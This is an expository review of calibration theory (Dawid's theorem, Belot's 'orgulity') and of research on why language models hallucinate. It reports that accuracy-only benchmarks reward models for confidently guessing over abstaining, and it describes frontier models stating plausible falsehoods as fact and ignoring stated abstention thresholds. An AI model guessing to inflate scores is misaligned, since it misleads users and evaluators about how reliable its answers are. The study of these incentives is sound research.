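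Sliwa and Horowitz object that White's rule discards the original evidence. Suppose two anesthesiologists, Anton and Anna, have the same medical evidence about a patient, and it strongly supports dose B over dose A. The hospital's chef confesses that he has put mushrooms that impair reasoning in their food, and that doctors in their state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. He is mistaken about the mushrooms, but they have no reason to doubt him. Anton has correctly concluded that B is right, while Anna has misread the evidence and concluded that A is. Under White's rule, Anton should have a credence of 0.6 in B and Anna should have the same credence in A, and neither has done anything wrong.

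The rule has an even stranger result for someone with no reason to doubt herself. Suppose the evidence supports rain to degree 0.8, but she misjudges it for the first time in her life and forms a credence of 0.8 that the day will be dry. Her expected reliability was 0.8, so she still complies with the rule.

Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different rule, *Evidential Calibration*. When the evidence favors a claim over its denial, the agent's credence in that claim should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess. Both doctors should then have a credence of 0.6 in B. The medical evidence determines which dose to favor, and the chef's confession determines how strongly to favor it. If the agent is certain that she has judged her evidence correctly, the rule reduces to following that evidence.

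This is a better verdict on Anna, but it doesn't help her. She believes the evidence favors A, so if she tries to follow the new rule, she will give A a credence of 0.6, just as she would under the old one.

Anton could instead treat the two kinds of evidence as bearing on separate questions, staying highly confident that B is right while doubting that his evidence supports it. Sliwa and Horowitz show that this leads to bad reasoning when the case repeats. Suppose Anton chooses doses for 20 patients in this way and is nearly certain of each one. He will then think that he got all 20 right. A doctor who is right 60% of the time would manage that about once in 27,000 attempts, so Anton should infer that the mushrooms didn't affect him, even though he hasn't checked any of the doses. If he gives each dose a credence of 0.6, he expects to have got about 12 right, which gives him no reason to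 draw that conclusion.

### Following a plan and making one

Schoenfield explains why both calibrationists and steadfasters can seem right. The usual argument from accuracy compares ways of responding to evidence by how accurate the agent can expect to be if she follows each one correctly. Suppose that on Sunday Aisha considers Monday's flight. She knows that hypoxia won't affect the fuel, so if the readings support "enough", her credence that there is enough should be 0.99 whether or not she will be impaired. Greaves and Wallace proved in 2006 that, under certain conditions, updating on what one learns has the highest expected accuracy. By this standard, Aisha should be steadfast.

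David Christensen, a calibrationist, suggested that Aisha really learns "I am impaired now" on Monday, which may bear on her reasoning in a way that "Aisha is impaired on Monday" does not. Schoenfield argues that this doesn't help, because the most accurate way to update on such evidence also leads to 0.99.

Schoenfield instead evaluates the plans by what Aisha can expect from *making* them, given that she may fail to carry them out. The table gives her expected Brier score, where lower is better.

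| Plan for Monday | If she carries it out correctly | If she picks the right answer only half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A credence of 0.99 in the answer the readings support | 0.0099 | 0.4901 |
| A credence of 0.5 in each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If she plans to be steadfast and is hypoxic, she will be almost certain of the wrong answer half the time, so planning to hold a confidence of 0.5 is better in the circumstances she has reason to fear. The second comparison seems the right one for an agent deciding how confident to be, because a plan that works only for people who make no mistakes is little use to someone who may be making one. That comparison also applies to a pilot who is breathing normally but doesn't know it.

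### A forecaster who is certain of his calibration

Aisha's doubts come from statistics about other pilots. A forecaster with a long record has more direct evidence about himself, since he can look up how often it rained when he said 30%. In 1982 Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster cannot doubt that he will be well calibrated in the long run, although a poor record would be a natural reason for doubt.

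Dawid's forecaster starts with coherent credences about every possible course of the weather. He learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next, and makes each forecast by updating on everything he has seen. As in Dawid's stricter tests, a critic chooses which days to check, for example all those on which the forecast is close to 0.3. Dawid proved that if she selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that the gap between his average forecast and the share of rainy days among those she selects will shrink to zero.

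In the proof, each day's error is the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, minus the forecast. If he forecasts 0.3, the error is 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, so by his own credences it averages zero. This is true whatever happened on earlier days, because his forecast already takes them into account. He therefore expects his errors to cancel out, and by his own credences their average over n selected days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000.

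To show that the average error goes to zero with probability 1, Dawid divides each day's error by the number of days selected so far and keeps a running total. The variance of this total never exceeds

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24

or about 0.41. The total is a *martingale*, which means that its next change always has an expected value of zero. A martingale with bounded variance settles down to a limit with probability 1, and if this weighted total settles down, the ordinary average of the errors must shrink to zero.

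The proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that he will actually be calibrated. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. That person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days. Dawid showed that a forecaster will almost certainly be well calibrated if his prior covers a suitable range of models and one of them is true. A forecaster's certainty about his calibration therefore depends on his certainty that his prior leaves out nothing important.

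### Why Dawid thought the result destructive

Dawid called the theorem's implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". Suppose that every day the forecaster names a median for tomorrow's highest temperature, a value he thinks it is as likely to exceed as to fall below. By his own credences, each day's result is like an independent toss of a fair coin, with heads meaning that the temperature exceeds his median. Over 100 days, the temperature exceeds his median 80 times. The probability of at least 80 heads in 100 tosses is less than one in a billion, so anyone else would conclude that his medians are too low.

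The forecaster can respond to the warm weather by raising his next median, as a sensible forecaster would have been doing all along. But once he has taken everything into account, his credence that tomorrow will be warmer than the median he has named must be 0.5. If his record leads him to think that the real probability is 0.8, he has two credences in the same event. He can't treat 0.8 as an update from 0.5, because his record was already part of the evidence for 0.5. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates in this setting is incoherent.

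A coherent forecaster must give a probability of zero to its own long-run miscalibration. This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called *Cromwell's rule*, which forbids giving a probability of zero to anything that might be true. Dawid would make an exception for events that nobody needs to take seriously, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board, but miscalibration does need to be taken seriously because most forecasters suffer from it.

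Dawid advises reasoners to treat their own credences like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and modify or discard when it doesn't. He admits that this is incoherent and is not guaranteed to improve calibration.

Kadane replied that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. He added that nobody could state complete credences in advance, because they would have to include responses to meteorological theories that don't yet exist. Another subjectivist reply, in *The calibration question* (1984), is that a forecaster may attribute bad experiences to luck, provided he balances this against a sense of how inadequate his knowledge is.

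The point about finite records isn't very reassuring, since the forecaster also thought a record as bad as 80 in 100 was almost impossible. Kadane also argues, more convincingly, that a real person who changes her methods after a bad season isn't abandoning a complete set of credences, because she never had one. But this defense applies only because she is not the agent the theory describes.

### Forecasting without learning the results

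The certainty depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, also considered someone who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes. They assumed that she regards the events as *exchangeable*, meaning that she thinks their order makes no difference. She then expects to be well calibrated if and only if she regards them as independent.

Suppose someone must give a probability of heads for each of 1,000 coin tosses before seeing any of them. If she knows the coin is fair, she says 0.5 each time and expects about half the tosses to land heads. If she has a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads, she also says 0.5 each time, but she thinks the share of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Her expected calibration error is then about 0.25. She is coherent, yet she has good reason to expect her forecasts to be badly calibrated. If she saw each result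 before forecasting the next toss, she could adjust her forecasts and would be certain of becoming calibrated.

The same is true of a long quiz whose answers come only at the end. Dawid cites a 1977 argument by Harrison that a person who is unsure of her calibration can't treat two questions as independent, even if one is about the height of the Eiffel Tower and the other is about the freezing point of mercury. The subjects are unrelated, but the same person answers both questions, so a bad mistake about one is a reason to worry about the other.

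Kadane and Lichtenstein point out that earlier calibration research had not tested whether people regarded the events as independent. They still suspect that its findings of widespread overconfidence are valid, but they think that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

### No forecaster is calibrated in every kind of weather

Dawid saw one way to avoid the conflict. If a coherent forecaster were guaranteed to be calibrated whatever the weather did, his certainty about his calibration would be justified. Dawid doubted that such a forecaster could exist, and in 1985 Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does.

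Oakes imagines that the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecaster gives a probability x of at most 0.5, the chance of rain is x + 0.5. If x is above 0.5, the chance is 1 − x.

| Forecast | Actual chance of rain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

The chance of rain never equals the forecast. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.3, it will rain on about 80% of those days. If he notices this and says 0.8 instead, the chance drops to 0.2. The construction works against any coherent forecaster, because his credences and the weather so far determine what he will say next. Foster and Vohra's forecaster, who chooses partly at random, avoids this because the weather has to be fixed before his next draw.

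Real rain doesn't respond to forecasts, although bank runs and elections might. The construction still shows that a coherent forecaster can't justify his certainty by proving that his method always works. He can only rely on his prior, which assigns zero probability to weather that would keep him miscalibrated.

### The charge of pride

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) extends the complaint from calibration to learning the truth. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Suppose an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the string is periodic, that is, whether it repeats a single block forever. She succeeds if her credence that it is periodic eventually reaches the correct side of 0.5 and stays there. She is *open-minded* if, whatever digits she has seen, further digits could still move her credence to either side of 0.5.

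Weatherson (2015) constructs such an agent in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*. She gives half her prior credence to the digits being tosses of a fair coin and spreads the other half over all the periodic strings, giving less to those with longer repeating blocks. After 01010101, her credence that the string is periodic is about 0.94. If the next digit is a 1, which breaks the pattern, her credence drops to about 0.004. If she then sees the same nine digits twice more, it rises above 0.99. If a string keeps switching between repetition and disruption, she will never stop changing her mind.

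Belot proves that for every open-minded agent, there are strings that keep her from ever settling on the truth, and that such strings are typical in one mathematical sense. This can be pictured as a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits, of any length, to a string. One wants the agent to settle on the truth, and the other wants her to keep changing her mind. The second player can always win by adding blocks that each move the agent's credence above 0.5 and then back below it. Yet the agent gives a probability of zero to the set of strings on which she would fail.

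In the same game, a player who always makes the weather contradict the forecast, and adds enough days at each turn, will keep any Bayesian forecaster miscalibrated, whether or not the forecaster is open-minded.

Belot objects that a reasonable person might choose the best method she can find and still think it has some chance of failing in the long run. Bayesians can have such doubts about shorter problems. In Weatherson's example, an agent will see only the first of three digits and must judge whether the three include more 1s than 0s. If she starts with equal credence in all eight possible strings, she has a credence of 0.75 that seeing the first digit will move her credence in "more 1s" to the correct side of 0.5. But when the string is endless and she will see every digit, she has to be certain of success.

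### Replies to Belot

Adam Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, rejects *countable additivity* as a requirement of reason, and argues that Bayesians who do the same are free to doubt, even very strongly, that they will reach the truth. Coherent credences add up over any finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, and countable additivity extends this to infinite lists. It rules out, for example, a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Each ticket would need a probability of zero, since any larger value would make the total exceed 1, but then the probabilities would add up to zero even though one ticket is sure to win.

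This has some support from the betting argument, since Dawid's version uses a finite number of bets and establishes only finite additivity. Dawid assumed countable additivity in his proof, but he believed his general conclusion would hold without it. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the credences Elga offers as modest are deceptive, because they allow evidence to lead an agent toward certainty in something false. Whether reason requires countable additivity remains unsettled, and *Beyond Finite Additivity* leaves the question open.

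Weatherson keeps countable additivity but rejects the assumption that an agent has a single credence in each claim. His agent has a set of probabilities, like the committee in the debate over imprecise credences, and succeeds only if every member eventually stays on the correct side of 0.5. He constructs an open-minded committee in which every member gives a probability of at least 0.5 to the committee's failure. Each member still gives probability 1 to its own success, but at most 0.5 to all the others succeeding. Weatherson compares this to a parliament, which can be modest even if none of its members are.

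The construction proves that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible, and Weatherson claims no more than that. He grants that nobody could rationally hold these particular credences, and that the modesty is fragile. Once the digits have repeated enough, all the members agree, and the committee becomes as sure of itself as any single Bayesian. The result also depends on a demanding definition of success, under which one stubborn member makes the whole committee fail.

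*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) rejects Belot's way of deciding which strings are typical, because it requires extreme prior credences about the long-run frequencies of events. In the two-player game, one player can always add enough 0s to bring the share of 1s below 1%, and later enough 1s to raise it above 99%. A typical string in Belot's sense therefore has a share of 1s that never settles, but nobody expects this of a coin. The paper proposes that Bayesians count as modest when new shared evidence can resolve their disagreements.

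Two other replies limit the charge. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) rejects the focus on infinite data and argues that most of the worry disappears for an agent who learns from a large but finite number of observations. *Pride and Probability* (2024) accepts Belot's standard of what is typical but shows that reaching the truth is also typical by that standard for several natural classes of problems. Failure can be typical only when the questions are complex enough.

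The objection to Belot's standard seems convincing. If nobody should expect to see the strings he calls typical, failing on them gives an agent no reason to expect failure. But his narrower point doesn't depend on what is typical. Unless a Bayesian gives up countable additivity or single credences, she must give zero credence to failing at these problems, which is hard to justify when she knows that she would fail on some strings.

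### Why the check has to come from outside

A Bayesian forecaster can therefore admit ignorance about each day's outcome and still be certain that his forecasts are well calibrated. He may sincerely say 0.5 every time when his record shows that he should be saying 0.8. Reporting his credence honestly won't reveal the problem, and neither will a strictly proper scoring rule, which only gives him a reason to report the 0.5 he believes.

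Someone else can coherently doubt the forecaster's calibration. Suppose a colleague starts with a uniform prior over how often the temperature exceeds the medians he names. After it has done so on 80 of 100 days, the rule of succession gives her a credence of 81/102, or 0.79, that it will do so tomorrow. She treats his median as she would treat a reading from a thermometer that always reads a few degrees low. Foster and Hart's procedure corrects forecasts mechanically in much the same way.

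If the colleague is also a coherent Bayesian, she must be just as certain of her own long-run calibration. She can still correct him, because her prior allowed for his errors and his did not. Similarly, Aisha couldn't test her reasoning in the cockpit by repeating the calculation with the same impaired mind, but she knew how often other pilots had got it right.

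## Why language models guess, and what changes when guessing is penalized

Dawid's forecaster arrives at a credence and then reports it, whereas a language model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives a probability to every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If a sentence has a probability of 1 in 365, the model will write it about once in 365 attempts, but the reader doesn't see that probability.

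Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated language model must produce *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that it presents as fact, even if everything in its training text is true. In this theorem, "calibrated" describes how often a model writes something, not how confident it is that an answer is right. The result is therefore compatible with the claim that a calibrated agent with little evidence can say so, as the passer-by does when he gives a date a probability of 1/365.

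### Calibrated texts and calibrated confidence

A language model has what Kalai and Vempala call *generative calibration* if, for every probability z, the pieces of information it produces with a probability of about z have an average probability of z in ordinary human writing.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in a model's training text, and the model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This satisfies generative calibration, because people who write about her would all give the same one of those dates, so the average probability of a date in their writing is also 1/365. When a user asks for the birthday, the model picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times in 365. If the user then asks how confident it is and it replies "1 in 365", its stated confidence is calibrated too. The model misleads the user when it gives the date without that confidence.

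| Reply about a birthday missing from the training text | Confidence if the user asks | Generative calibration | Calibrated confidence | False replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 1/365 | Yes | Yes | 99.7% |
| A random date | 90% | Yes | No | 99.7% |
| "I don't know" | 1/365 for any date | No | Yes | None |

The honest reply in the last row fails generative calibration because the table assumes that human writers always give a date. Real writers sometimes admit ignorance, but their admissions reflect their own knowledge rather than the model's. Someone writing an obituary, for example, has usually looked up the date. If 5% of the people who write about such birthdays say they don't know them, a model with generative calibration will give that answer 5% of the time, and about 95% of its replies will be false.

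### Why facts seen once predict hallucinations

Developers begin by *pretraining* a model to predict text. The model's loss on each token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. This is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in human writing. Suppose writers always follow "was born on" with a date. For a person it has never seen, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has an average loss of 5.90. If it gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest evenly over the dates, its average loss would be 8.20. Pretraining thus discourages admissions of ignorance, even though its scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, because it scores predictions of what a writer will say, and the writer usually knows the answer.

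Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that writes whole sentences like this will nearly always be making them up.

How often this happens depends on how much of human writing is about facts that the training text left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this share, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 9,999 is about that person. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

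A model with generative calibration must devote about the same share of its output to new facts. But it can't tell which of the possible new statements are true, so nearly all of that output will be false. Under the assumption that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, Kalai and Vempala prove that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

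where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from generative calibration. The third term is tiny for lunches, which have an enormous number of false combinations of person, food, place and day. But there are only 364 false dates for each true birthday, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound tells us nothing unless more than 82% of the facts appear only once.

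Kalai and Vempala caution that hallucination is not inevitable. Post-training, the second stage of training, adjusts a pretrained model to behave as a useful assistant and can reduce hallucinations by giving up generative calibration. They also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about arithmetic, which follows rules.

The paper reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were better calibrated before post-training than after it. But it acknowledges that the chart measures confidence in answers, which its theorem doesn't cover. A model that starts saying "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays has to lose generative calibration, but it doesn't have to get worse at judging how likely its answers are to be right.

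### A bound that allows for abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an article in *Nature*, extend the theorem to models that answer questions and can abstain. They start by relating the writing of true statements to an easier task, which is to tell true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in human writing, and half are errors, drawn evenly from a list of plausible ones. The model can take this test by calling a text valid whenever it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of errors on the list. If V is the number of valid texts, then

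rate of errors in the model's own writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − V/E − δ

The quantity δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it classifies as valid and the total probability of those texts in human writing. It is zero under generative calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, training could lower the loss just by scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down.

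The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If the model calls an error valid, it would write that error with a probability above 1/E. The error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test. If the model rejects valid texts, calibration requires it to give all the texts it rejects the same total probability as they have in human writing, to within δ. At most V of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones account for at most V/E of that total and the rest must go to errors.

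The unknown birthday shows how tight this bound can be. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as errors and gets half the test wrong. The bound then implies that at least 363 in 364 of the dates it writes are false, and the actual share is 364 in 365.

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues then derive a bound in terms of s, the share of training examples that answer a question the training text answers only once. With at least 99% probability,

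error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/K is 2/364, or about 0.005, so the bound is now informative.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The second figure is rounded, since with δ at zero the formula gives about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million. The paper's supplement also describes a model with generative calibration whose hallucination rate is barely above the bound. It memorizes every answer in its training text and guesses evenly about everything else, abstaining only as often as human writers do. All its mistakes therefore concern people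 who never appear in the training text, and the facts that appear once only help to estimate how many of those people there are.

The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person comes up in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. False training text would plausibly cause more errors, but a mismatch between users' questions and the training text could raise or lower the error rate. If people mostly ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the training text, they will see fewer hallucinations than the formula predicts.

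Some errors have other causes. Authors publicize their books and articles, so most references appear many times in the training text and the bound for them is low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than databases do. Models also have trouble counting letters because they split text into tokens instead of letters. In tests for the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in ten separate attempts.

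Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, describes another impossibility theorem, proved by Bastounis and others in 2024, that has the same exception. Systems that always answer, and answer consistently when a question is reworded, must hallucinate infinitely often on certain classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic, unless they can in effect say "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for the proof to apply to them.

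### Why abstaining never wins when only right answers count

In a summary of their preprint for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. In their view, models still guess after post-training because most tests, like the birthday exam, reward guessing by giving a blank no more credit than a wrong answer.

The *Nature* article proves that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Some response must be correct, so if there are finitely many possible responses, at least one has a positive probability of being correct. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero.

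Kalai and colleagues examined ten *benchmarks* (standard tests that developers use to compare models) from four popular rankings. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. Other language models rate the replies from 1 to 10. Their instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

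Kalai and colleagues illustrate how this affects a ranking by giving two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without a grading rule and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
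| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini if only right answers count, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each error, o4-mini would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook the other. The share of questions it answered rose from 37% to 98.5%, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without that instruction. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, but the usual grading counted every abstention as a failure.

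Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to select data, designs and finished models, so the grading shapes how models behave. This is very plausible, but their evidence shows the direction of the incentive, not its strength. Developers evidently care about more than the share of correct answers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it left most of these questions unanswered, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

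### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding the grading rule to each question, which they call an *open rubric*. For example, the question might be followed by an instruction to abstain if the answer is less than 75% likely to be correct, and a statement that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. This is the threshold rule for exams with t = 0.75, and the equivalent error penalty is 3. The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, although its formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would answer whenever it was more than 67% sure.

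They tested the proposal in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, again with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

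This check uses the probabilities behind a model's text to estimate how much confidence its answer deserves. If a model picks birthdays at random, two answers to the same question will match only once in 365 tries on average. If it gives one date a probability of 0.9, they will match at least 81% of the time. The check can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

The table gives average scores on the scale where abstaining earns 0.

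| Model | Consistency check | Rule unstated, penalty 0 | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
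| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under the usual grading, so a developer seeking a higher ranking would leave it out. Under a stated rule, it raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. All the differences in the table between scores with and without the check are statistically significant.

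The improvement at a stated penalty of 0 is weaker evidence for the proposal than the results at a penalty of 1. Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is 0, so Kalai and colleagues instead had each model choose the better of its two answers, which a developer could do on an ordinary benchmark without stating any rule. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule without the check was enough to raise GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

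At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they were given the rule. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence, because a calibrated model that applied the rule correctly would answer only when its chance of being right was above 75% or 90%, respectively, and could expect to score at least zero. But a calibrated model might also score below zero if it didn't apply the threshold, and a negative score alone doesn't show whether the cause was overconfidence or a failure to follow the rule.

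### How often frontier models abstain

The scores also show how often these models abstained when nobody told them how errors would count. A penalty of 1 lowers the average score by the share of wrong answers, so the difference between the two columns for an unstated rule equals that share. Because the published scores are rounded, the figures below could be off by a percentage point or two.

| Model, without the check or a stated rule | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share correct among its answers |
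|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |

Gemini 3 Pro got the most answers right but almost never abstained, even though it was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions but was wrong on nearly half of those it answered. With the consistency check, the models' wrong answers fell to between 9% and 20% of all questions.

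These models all came out in 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the figures describe the frontier at the start of 2026. The models were run at default settings on a single set of obscure questions. Kalai and colleagues didn't equalize the models' costs, and they caution against treating the experiment as a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses a "net score" that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. Ravikumar reports that only 3 of 36 models scored above zero on a 2025 index with the same penalty.

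Ravikumar also reports a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and others that training models to reason at length made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining when they should. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

Language models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Most models had a calibration error above 70% when Kalai and colleagues checked its leaderboard in June 2025. They add that a calibration score can't replace a measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the largest error possible. The first model's low confidence offers some protection, but only to readers who take it into account.

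### Whether models apply the threshold they read

Kalai and colleagues' four models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Moon investigated whether such an increase means that a model is following the rule. He tested 12 *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved at different points in its training, on short factual questions. The checkpoints had 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small, and came from three stages of post-training in four openly published projects. Some prompts included only the stated rule, and others also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

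| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds. Other wording changes also had large effects. At 0.75, an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate, with no stated threshold, led to 55% abstention. The rule plus a request to keep the reply to a few words led to 9%.

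A model that always abstains may still be following the rule. If it gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain at all three thresholds. Moon notes that most of the results with the added line are consistent with this. But such low confidence would be badly calibrated. He separately asked each checkpoint whether its answers were correct, used the graded results to convert its replies into probabilities, and gave an answer only if its probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this procedure answered 46% of the questions on average and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints had answered only 7%.

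The results without the line are harder to reconcile with the rule. On about 40% of the questions, one checkpoint's choices to answer or abstain across five thresholds were inconsistent with any fixed credence, such as declining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one. The average for all 12 checkpoints was 13.5%. Moon also told the checkpoints the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. So the checkpoints seem to fail at least partly in applying the threshold, and not only in judging the chance of being right.

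Moon's procedure for applying the threshold from outside is only a partial remedy, because it needs suitable graded questions. When he set the probabilities using one collection of trivia questions and applied them to another, the procedure did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than abstaining every time. When he swapped the collections, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5.

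These small models may not be a good guide to frontier systems. Moon gave his four fully trained checkpoints 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, and they scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, as the frontier models had. But none of them abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. One larger model, with 32 billion parameters, scored well above zero at 0.75 on his main questions, so not all open models fail.

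Three other studies from 2026, which Moon summarizes, give a mixed picture:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RiskEval, by Wang and others | The stated penalty for errors | Abstention hardly changed, but applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their scores |
| Kumaran and others | The confidence threshold in the instructions | Large models abstained more as it rose, but not as the rule required |
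| I-CALM, by Zong and others | The reward for abstaining and the penalty for errors | The reward had a far larger effect than the penalty |

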